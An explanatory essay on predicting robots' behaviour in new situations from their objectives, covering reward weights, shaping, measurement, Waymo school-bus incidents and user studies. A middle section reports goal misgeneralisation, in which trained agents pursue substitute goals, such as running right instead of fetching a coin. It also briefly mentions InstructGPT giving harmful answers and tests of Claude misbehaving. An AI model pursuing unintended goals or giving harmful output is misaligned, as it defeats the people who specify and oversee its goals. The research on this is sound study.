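# Predicting a robot's behaviour in new situations from knowledge of its objective

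## The claim that knowing a robot's objective makes it predictable

Many robots plan by scoring their possible courses of action and taking the one that scores highest. The scoring rule is the robot's objective, or reward function. People who ride in, work beside or walk past these robots need to predict what the robots will do, often in situations where they have not seen one act before. One proposal in robotics is that people can do this if they understand the robot's objective.

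Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, illustrate the proposal with a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, with another car in the way. The self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind the other car, because under its objective speeding up to merge in front is too risky. A passenger who knows that the car is defensive, and that its objective gives safety much more weight than efficiency, expects the braking, while one who doesn't is surprised and possibly frightened. Huang and colleagues generalize from cases like this that a good understanding of a robot's objective is the key to anticipating what it will do in new situations.

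Calling a robot's objective "key" to predicting its behaviour can mean that understanding the objective is enough for good predictions, or that good predictions are impossible without it. The second reading is hard to defend for familiar situations, since a commuter who has ridden through the same junction a hundred times can predict the braking from memory. The claim therefore concerns new situations, where memory doesn't directly help.

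### Objectives, environments and trajectories

An environment is one situation the robot acts in. For a car, it includes the lanes, the movements of the other cars and the car's own starting position. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one environment. A policy maps every situation to the action the robot takes in it. An environment is novel to an observer who has not seen the robot act there.

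People usually think in strategies rather than exact trajectories. A strategy is a class of trajectories that look like the same manoeuvre, even if they differ by a metre or half a second. For example, people see merging ahead of a car and merging behind it as two different strategies.

The objective itself has two ingredients. Features are the things it counts. The simulated car of Huang and colleagues has five: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Weights give how much each feature counts, and in which direction. To score a trajectory, one totals each feature over its whole course, multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results:

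R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of feature totals and θ the list of weights. In a given environment, the robot takes the trajectory with the largest R. Huang and colleagues point out that this linear form loses no generality, because a feature can be arbitrarily complicated. But any complexity then has to go into the features, and a passenger can hardly reason about a feature that takes a page of code to define.

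*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives a smaller example, a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for going through mud. In one environment, the way around the mud takes two extra steps, so the robot goes around and loses 2 points instead of 3. In another, the detour would take four extra steps, so the robot drives through the mud. Someone who had watched only the first delivery could reasonably conclude that the robot avoids mud, and would then get the second delivery wrong. Knowing the penalties would let them predict both correctly. The claim is attractive because the objective stays the same even when the behaviour changes from one environment to the next.

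### What it means to know an objective

Huang and colleagues require only that a passenger have an implicit, qualitative understanding of the trade-offs the robot makes, such as people express when they call a car defensive or aggressive. The passenger does not have to assign the correct score to a particular manoeuvre, or to know the objective in the most demanding sense, which would mean being able to write it down with all its features and weights.

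Only the proportions between the weights affect the robot's behaviour. If an engineer multiplied every weight by ten, the best trajectory in every environment would stay the same. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1.

The proportions can matter a good deal, though. To predict both deliveries, an observer has to know that the robot treats mud as worse than two steps but not as bad as four. Knowing only that "mud is bad" is not enough. A rough idea of the robot's priorities is sufficient when the best trajectory is far better than the alternatives, but the observer needs nearly quantitative knowledge when a small change in the proportions would change which trajectory is best. How well an observer must understand the objective therefore depends on the environment, and the observer may not know in advance what the environment will be like.

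Much work on robot motion assumes that the observer knows only the robot's destination, not its full objective. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) defines predictable motion as the motion a person would expect if they already knew what position the robot was trying to reach. Even this expectation usually depends on an assumption about what the robot minimizes. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), the most predictable path to a known goal is the one that minimizes a cost function, typically path length. This may be all an observer needs to predict how an arm will reach across an empty table. But knowing that the car is heading for the right lane doesn't tell the passenger whether it will merge ahead or behind, because both maneuvers end in that lane.

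### Four premises

If understanding the objective is to be enough for prediction, four things have to be true.

1. The robot's behaviour follows from its objective.
2. The observer's idea of the objective is right.
3. The observer can work out the best behaviour from the objective.
4. The observer sees the situation as the robot does.

Huang and colleagues base the link between objective and behaviour on the standard model of a rational agent. They write that most robots act to maximise expected cumulative reward, so a robot's behaviour follows directly from what it optimises. The link weakens if the planning software returns a trajectory that is not the best one, or if another part of the robot overrides the plan. A passenger could then understand the objective perfectly and still be surprised by what the robot does.

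Knowing a robot's objective means knowing which features it includes as well as how they are weighted. Experiments in this field mostly tell people the features. Huang and colleagues assume that their observer knows which features are relevant, and leave the question of how people and robots might come to agree on them to future work. Lee and colleagues told participants the features and left them only the weights to infer. Passengers outside the laboratory are not given such a list. A passenger who has never considered that the car might count passenger comfort is missing a term of the sum, and a better estimate of the other weights will not add it.

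Knowing a robot's objective is different from being able to work out the best behaviour for it. Lee and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to derive the best behaviour from a numerical reward function, particularly when it has many features or when a feature such as aggressiveness is hard to define. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out a plan from them. The mud example takes a moment's arithmetic, but a merge at motorway speed involves several features that change continuously, and the passenger has perhaps a second or two to work it out.

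Predicting a robot's behaviour also requires knowing the situation it is in. A robot computes its trajectory from its own record of the environment, while people, as Huang and colleagues note, lack direct access to the environment's exact state. If the passenger is sitting in the back and cannot see the car in the right lane, the braking will surprise them, however well they understand defensive driving. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows everything about the robot's world except the weights. Some planning research does model it, such as the framework in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which includes sensor models that represent what a person can and cannot observe of the robot.

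The prediction depends on all of these premises, so it can be wrong if any one of them fails. A wrong prediction does not by itself show which premise failed. A participant who expects the delivery robot to go around the mud may have the wrong weight in mind, or may have the right weight but have miscounted the steps. To tell these errors apart, an experimenter has to test knowledge of the objective separately from knowledge of the behaviour.

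A more basic objection is that people may not use an objective to predict robots at all. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call the assumption that observer and robot share a cost function "convenient but restrictive". They argue that people's expectations rarely take the form of an explicit cost function, and that an observer need not mentally rerun the robot's optimiser. They propose collecting the motions that people would choose or endorse for a task, fitting a probability distribution to them, and rating a robot's motion by its probability under that distribution. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that people became significantly better at predicting a robot's motion after watching it move, without being taught about objectives, although the benefit depended on how natural the motion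 was.

Neither point refutes Huang and colleagues' claim. People who watch a robot may be learning its objective without noticing, and a distribution fitted to one set of tasks may not hold for very different tasks. But the objection does mean that a correct prediction is weak evidence that the person reasoned from the objective.

### How researchers measure prediction

The simplest test is multiple choice. Huang and colleagues showed each participant four trajectories in a new environment and asked which best matched the car's driving style, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was this rating, made negative if the answer was wrong, which penalises confident mistakes.

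The choice of incorrect options affects what the test can detect. Each set of four options contained two trajectories from each of two strategies, so a participant who knew only that the car would merge behind, and guessed between the two trajectories that did, would be right half the time. To keep the options from looking too similar, the experimenters also required every incorrect option to score below a threshold under the car's true objective.

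Other researchers ask for the whole trajectory. In the grid-world studies of Lee and colleagues, participants entered the path they expected the robot to take. They were much less likely to succeed by chance than in a multiple-choice test, and they had to produce an answer rather than recognise one. In 2022, Lee and colleagues marked each path only as optimal or not.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) instead measured regret, which is the score of the robot's best trajectory minus the score of the trajectory the person predicted, both under the robot's true objective. Regret is zero when the person predicted a best trajectory. Sanneman and Shah propose dividing the difference by the best score so that results from different tasks share a scale. This division doesn't work properly without an adjustment when scores are negative,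 as they are wherever every step is penalised.

These measures can give different results for the same person. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reports both a yes/no score and regret because a yes/no score may be too coarse. It fails a path with one wasted step just as completely as a path that ignores the objective. Regret distinguishes these two paths, but it can be the same for people with opposite beliefs about the robot. In the delivery robot example, a person who underestimates the penalty for mud predicts that the robot will drive through it in the first environment. That path scores −3 against the robot's −2, a regret of 1. A person who overestimates the penalty predicts the long detour in the second environment, which scores −4 against −3, also a regret of 1.

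A bigger problem is that a close estimate of a robot's weights may still predict its behaviour poorly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied the reverse case, where a robot estimates a person's weights, but the mathematics is the same. In their example, a vehicle trades path length against jerkiness, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, the other 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally far off. In one environment, the first estimate leads to a regret, or loss in score, of 0.08 and the second to 0.52. With the goal in a different place, the second does better, with a regret of 0 against 0.17 for the first. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that, in the worst case, the loss can be arbitrarily large however close an estimate comes to the true proportions, unless it matches them exactly.

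The best trajectory can stay the same over a range of weights in the robot's objective and then jump, so a nearly correct understanding of the objective does not guarantee a nearly correct prediction. These jumps also limit what a single test can show. Across randomly generated problems, Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared how well the same estimated weights performed in one environment and in another. The average correlation was 0.44 for a navigation task and 0.48 for a driving task, against 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. A person who predicts a car well in one unfamiliar scene may do poorly in the next, so a fair test needs several scenes.

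Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar split in people's answers. A factor analysis of several measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's gave two components, one for agreement on features and weights and the other for agreement on the resulting behaviour.

Regret also measures errors by the robot's objective, which may not reflect how much they matter to a bystander. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that passes an obstacle on one side until the weight on path length is high enough, then switches to the other. Near the switch, the two routes score almost the same, so a pedestrian who expects the robot to pass on the left when it passes on the right has made a serious mistake with almost no regret. The threshold that Huang and colleagues set for wrong options would tend to keep such near-ties out of a multiple-choice test too. A yes/no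 mark on a drawn trajectory would catch the error.

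## Whether a robot's behaviour follows from its objective

In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a robot with weights θ in environment E takes the trajectory

ξ* = arg max θ·φ(ξ), with ξ ranging over all trajectories possible in E

where "arg max" picks out the ξ that makes θ·φ(ξ) largest. The environment determines which trajectories are possible and what feature totals each would collect, so an observer who knows the weights still has to compare the options in the scene at hand.

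### Where the choice switches

Lee and colleagues' delivery robot loses 3 points for each mud square and 1 for each step. If the direct route crosses n mud squares and the way around takes k extra steps, the robot goes around when k is less than 3n, since the steps common to both routes cancel out.

To predict the robot's choices, an observer must know roughly how much its objective penalises mud, but not the exact figure. On a square grid, any two routes between the same squares differ in length by an even number of steps, so avoiding a single mud square never adds exactly three steps. Anyone who puts the penalty for mud between 2 and 4 will therefore predict the robot's choice correctly in every environment with one mud square.

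Wider patches of mud expose smaller errors. The table compares the robot with three mistaken observers.

| Mud squares | Extra steps | Robot | Observer who puts mud at 2.5 | Observer who puts mud at 3.9 | Observer who thinks it always avoids mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | around | around | around | around |
| 1 | 4 | through | through | through | around |
| 3 | 8 | around | through | around | around |
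| 3 | 10 | through | through | around | around |

The robot's choice switches where the number of extra steps per mud square equals the cost of mud. An observer who is wrong about that cost makes a wrong prediction only if the number of extra steps per mud square lies between the believed cost and the true one. This happens to an observer who believes the cost is 2.5 when the detour is eight extra steps for three mud squares (about 2.67 per square), and to one who believes it is 3.9 when the detour is ten (about 3.33). An observer with a small error can therefore predict correctly in many environments and have no warning before the one where the prediction fails.

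At the switching point, the robot loses 6 points whether it crosses two mud squares or takes a six-step detour, so its objective doesn't determine which it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the best policies for an objective as a set that may have several members. Something outside the objective has to break the tie, such as the order in which the software lists the routes, or a random draw. Symmetry makes ties fairly common. For example, a robot facing a pillar in the middle of a corridor may score left and right equally. A pedestrian who knows the robot's objective perfectly can narrow its path to two options, but may still guess wrong about which one it will take.

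Near-ties also make a robot hard to predict if it optimises imperfectly. Skalse and colleagues analyse several models, including the Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A is the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Suppose the two routes are the only options and β is 1. A robot that loses 2 points on one route and 3 on the other takes the better route about 73% of the time. If the gap were 3 points, it would do so about 95% of the time. An observer can therefore predict such a robot confidently only where the alternatives are much worse.

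### Different objectives, same behaviour

Two different objectives can also lead to the same behaviour everywhere, even if neither is a rescaled version of the other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for a change now known as potential-based shaping. It replaces a reward function R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

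This change does not alter the best behaviour because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the discount multiplies by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the first. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the total discounted reward of every trajectory from that state changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

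For the delivery robot, suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the destination, ignoring mud, and there is no discounting. The penalty for a step towards the destination falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty for a step away rises from 1 to 2. The penalty for mud stays at 3. The two-step detour contains one step away and one extra step back towards the destination, so its total penalty is still 2.

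One observer might think that the robot's objective penalises wasted steps, and another that it penalises moving away from the destination but not walking itself. They would make the same predictions in every case despite disagreeing about the objective. Only one of them matches the code, but someone who just needs to predict what the robot will do could rely on either. A fair test of whether someone understands an objective should therefore accept any objective that leads to the same predictions.

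Engineers often add such terms to guide a robot while it learns, but they can easily add ones that don't cancel out. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a 3-point bonus for every step towards the destination, with no matching penalty for steps away. The robot loses 1 point by stepping back and earns 2 by stepping forward again, so it does best by moving back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

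With such assumptions, many more objectives become equivalent. Skalse and colleagues point out, for example, that one can arbitrarily change the reward for an impossible transition. Two delivery robots whose objectives differ only in the penalty for crossing ice will behave identically all summer. This kind of equivalence is dangerous for prediction in new settings because it can end when conditions change, in this case when ice forms. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), uses Amin and Singh's terms for the distinction. "Representational" ambiguity, such as rescaling, never affects behaviour, whereas "experimental" ambiguity means that the objectives agree in the situations observed so far but would disagree in others.

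### What the objective leaves out

The weights don't determine how much future rewards count in the robot's decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions can give identical behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. The proof takes a route through three states, raises the reward for the first step by γ₁X and lowers the reward for the second by X. A robot with discount factor γ₁ multiplies the later loss by γ₁, so the changes cancel. If γ₁ = 0.9 and X = 10, for example, it gains 9 and loses 9. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.5, the later loss counts as only 5, so the changes make the route worth 4 points more.

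Discounting can also reverse the delivery robot's choice with its weights unchanged. Suppose the direct route takes six steps, the first of them through mud, and the way around takes ten. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and mud adds 3. Without discounting, the robot goes through the mud, because the added penalty of 3 is less than the 4 for the extra steps on the way around. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for those four steps shrinks to about 1.8 because they come at the end of the trip, so the robot goes around. An observer who knows the penalties but not the discount factor would get this wrong. If the robot plans only a few steps ahead, mud beyond that horizon has no effect on its choice until it gets closer.

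The formula also treats the environment, including the movements of the other cars, as known in advance. On a real road, the car has to detect other road users and predict what they will do, and its best trajectory depends on those predictions. A change in how it predicts can change its behaviour even if every weight stays the same.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened an investigation that October. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. An observer who believed that the car's objective gave safety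 far more weight than speed would have expected it to stay where it was.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car out of the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

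A passenger who had learned the car's priorities before the update could thus have been surprised after it, even though the feature responsible was an old one. But bad prediction was only part of the problem. Waymo's remedy stopped the software from putting "don't block others" above "stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on", which is a change to the objective's priorities. This suggests that the old ordering was already wrong and that the earlier predictions had kept it from showing. The match with θ·φ is loose, because Waymo describes features and priorities rather than a single scoring formula.

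The fix reached all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents that month after an earlier update. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms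 were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published this account.

A child at that bus stop could see the flashing lights but not the message from Michigan. Even a car whose objective puts school buses above everything else may drive on if it receives the wrong answer about what is in front of it. The premise that people on the pavement see the situation as the robot does is hard to satisfy, because the robot can also be using information from a person hundreds of miles away.

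In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If most of the incidents came after the fix, either the fix was incomplete or the mechanism Waymo described was not the only cause.

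A robot may also detect a hazard and not respond as expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from a separate recall, describes a problem in which a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

### When a trained system pursues another goal

The arg max formula describes a robot that compares trajectories when it acts. A robot trained by reinforcement learning (RL) may not do this. During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The finished network can then map observations straight to actions without evaluating the reward function. It may also have learned to pursue something else that earned just as much reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

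Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue a different goal from the one they were rewarded for. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns points, 10 of them, only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Someone who had read the reward function would have expected it to go for the coin.

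In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Later, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

One test examined the agents' "critic", the part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The critic is the nearest thing in such a system to an internal scoring rule. In CoinRun, it gave its highest values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through, leaving behind the states that its critic rated highest. Even an engineer who could read the critic's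 values would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern in other kinds of system. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe them.

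A second agent collected apples and shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which had therefore experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

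Some failures in new environments are not goal misgeneralisation. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's image input upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which nobody could have predicted from any sensible goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares how probable a trajectory is under an agent pursuing some reward and under a policy without a goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a policy that walked to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and a policy that got stuck a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

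These experiments refute the claim that behaviour follows from the objective, if the objective is the one the designers wrote down. The claim can still hold if the objective is instead a goal that the behaviour is consistent with. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as carrying out that goal well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. In this sense, "run to the right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour very well. But the designers never wrote that goal down, and even they could confirm it only by testing the agent in levels where running right would not also get the coin.

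#### How much training it takes to separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explained why a small share may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in a share α of the training environments. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 point in each of those environments and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the policy with the wrong goal.

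They then trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. The mouse learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese, unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. A version of the keys-and-chests game had a similar threshold. In a third game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it elsewhere about 1% of the time was enough. The amount of varied training a robot needs therefore depends on the task, so CoinRun's 2% is not a general rule.

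Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training environments. The adversary looks for environments where the policy has the highest regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible score. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average score for any mix of the environments considered. In the experiments, the strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score in each maze, worked even when only 1 in 100,000 of the underlying training mazes separated the goals. But in the keys-and-chests task, a version that had to estimate the best possible scores did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a reliable reward in the rare situations where the goals conflict, and a designer is likely to have overlooked those situations.

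#### Predicting the goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether it is possible to predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

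The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in their training had required consistency. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents also retained some preference for features of the first object after training on the second, so an observer who knew only the latest training objective would have missed part of what influenced their choices.

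Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. The model scores an object by adding up the weights for the object's features, much like θ·φ, and simulates how each stage of training changes those weights. After fitting the model to agents with one stage of training, they could use it to predict the preferences of agents with two.

This is the best evidence so far that a simple objective can predict a trained system's behaviour in new environments even when it isn't the objective the designers chose. However, it comes from one type of network in one type of maze, and the details may not carry over. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Passengers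 and pedestrians would need to know a good deal about a robot's training to use a model like this, and they usually don't.

Language models raise a similar problem. Their developers publish principles that users might treat as a guide to behaviour, but reading these is not enough to predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar context. Shah and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave informative answers even when they were harmful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits, while training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*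 (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Driving by imitation

A driving network that learns only by imitation may have no trade-off for its developer to disclose. Training adjusts the network so that its steering or path matches, as closely as possible, what human drivers did in recordings. This objective contains no weight for safety or efficiency, and in traffic, the trained network can produce a path without scoring alternatives.

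Such a network can still drive in a way that people would call defensive or aggressive. If most of the recorded drivers merged behind other cars when the gap was small, the network will probably do so too. But the recordings combine the habits of many drivers, who may have made different trade-offs. The network may also have learned to brake in response to something that merely tended to accompany small gaps. An engineer could fit a reward function to the network's behaviour with the methods researchers use to infer objectives from human behaviour. The fitted function would describe what the network did in the scenes used for fitting, and the engineer would need to test how accurate it is in other scenes.

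Developers can also combine imitation with explicit rules, for example by having a network propose several paths and a separate program reject any that come too close to a pedestrian. If the developer tells people the rule, they can predict which paths the program will reject, but not which of the remaining paths the car will take.

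## Whether people who are told the objective can work out the behaviour

Suppose a robot always takes the course of action that scores highest under its objective, and an observer knows that objective exactly. To predict the robot's behaviour, the observer still has to work out which course of action scores highest in the current scene. The robot has a planning program for this, while a person has to do it in their head or, in some experiments, with a calculator.

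### Judging a route from exact prices

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, came close to testing this step by itself. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of planning.) Participants imagined sending a robot across a building to deliver a package, balancing travel time against collisions with obstacles and intrusion into private areas. The researchers gave each participant a dollar price per unit of all three factors, such as $1 per second of travel, which amounts to a complete set of weights.

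They then saw a map with the robot's proposed route, together with its travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusiveness, and had to say whether it was the best route at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the robot had planned with different weights. Sukkerd and colleagues presented the prices as the participant's own priorities, which the robot might not share. But someone who knows a robot's objective would do the same calculation to check whether it would choose a given route.

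The experimenters screened for people who could do the arithmetic. Recruits had to pass a test on applying prices to a plan, and during the study they had to calculate the total cost of each proposed route. Of 106 participants, 7 gave invalid answers to these calculations or to an easy check question, leaving 99, who each judged three scenarios. These people could score a route they were shown, so the hard part was thinking of other routes that might score better.

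Fifty of the 99 participants had help with this from contrastive explanations, which explain a choice by comparing it with an alternative. For each of the three concerns, the software looked for a route that did better on that concern and reported what the robot would gain and lose by taking it. For example, the robot might have rejected a route that was 5 minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. These participants saw one to three alternatives each. The other 49 saw only the proposed route and its figures.

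Sukkerd and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the answers. In rounded form, it gives

x = 0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M

where E is 1 for participants with explanations and M is 1 when the proposed route was not the best. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a typical participant on a typical question, this works out as follows.

| | Route was the best | Route was not the best |
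|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With contrastive explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, a typical participant called the route the best one 68% of the time when it was, and 56% of the time when it wasn't. Their answers depended only weakly on whether the route was the best, even though they had exact weights and could use a calculator. One plausible reason is that people who look for a better route and don't find one accept the route they have.

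They also had little sense of when they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants without explanations rated their confidence at about 2.8 whether or not the route was the best. Explanations raised this by 0.42.

Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. That figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The gain in probability is smaller, from 68% to 89% or from 44% to 75%, but still large for one to three extra routes. The explanations couldn't guarantee a right answer, because the software chose the alternatives using the robot's weights for the other two concerns. A participant could evaluate every alternative correctly and still not see the route that was best under their own weights.

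Participants judged a plan rather than predicting one. The poor results without explanations still bear on prediction, because anyone who could work out the best route from the prices could have answered by checking whether the robot had proposed it. The good results with explanations apply less readily to prediction, because they came from comparing alternatives with a route the robot had already chosen, which someone predicting the route wouldn't have. Participants also did not learn the robot's priorities by watching it drive through other buildings, so the experiment is not evidence that demonstrations help.

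The contrast in Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations may not have been what helped participants either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a user study of explanations that cover an agent's whole policy, in which contrastive explanations had no general advantage over complete ones of similar size. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants probably benefited because the software had done some of the searching for them.

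### Explaining the weights or showing the behaviour

Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of an objective into two categories. "Feature space" explanations describe the features and their weights. They can give the whole reward function, only its most important features, or an abstraction that merges several features into a broader one. "Policy space" explanations show the robot's behaviour, such as its best trajectory or what it does in a few important situations.

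Giving people the whole reward function is the most direct option, but Sanneman and Shah see three ways it can fail. There may be too many features to think about at once. The features may mean nothing to a person, as can happen in deep reinforcement learning. And people who understand all the features and weights may still be unable to turn them into a plan. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants had only three features, all easy to understand, so their mistakes probably came from the last problem.

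Sanneman and Shah expected explanations of features to work better in simple domains and explanations through behaviour to work better in complex ones. They compared a broad range of explanations in experiments that varied the number of features in the reward function. According to *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood reward functions with more features less well and found them more work. Direct information about the reward was still effective at every level of complexity, and abstractions were the next most effective. In the most complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants, while full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload.

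This result favours telling people the objective, but how strongly it shows that they can predict behaviour depends on how understanding is measured. The tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021 count questions about features and weights as much as questions about behaviour. People who have just read a list of the weights have an obvious advantage on the first kind, so a good overall score could come partly from repeating what they read.

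Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, reported the two kinds of test separately. One experiment used a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. Participants saw a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, while others used divisions that had little to do with value, such as vertical strips. The experimenters measured how misleading a map was by its distortion, which is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction of each square's value from its region.

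Participants then ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would collect the most reward. The path received the score

1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

where each R is the true reward of a path. A best path scores 1 and a worst path scores 0. Dividing by the gap between best and worst also avoids the trouble that Sanneman and Shah's earlier formula had with negative scores.

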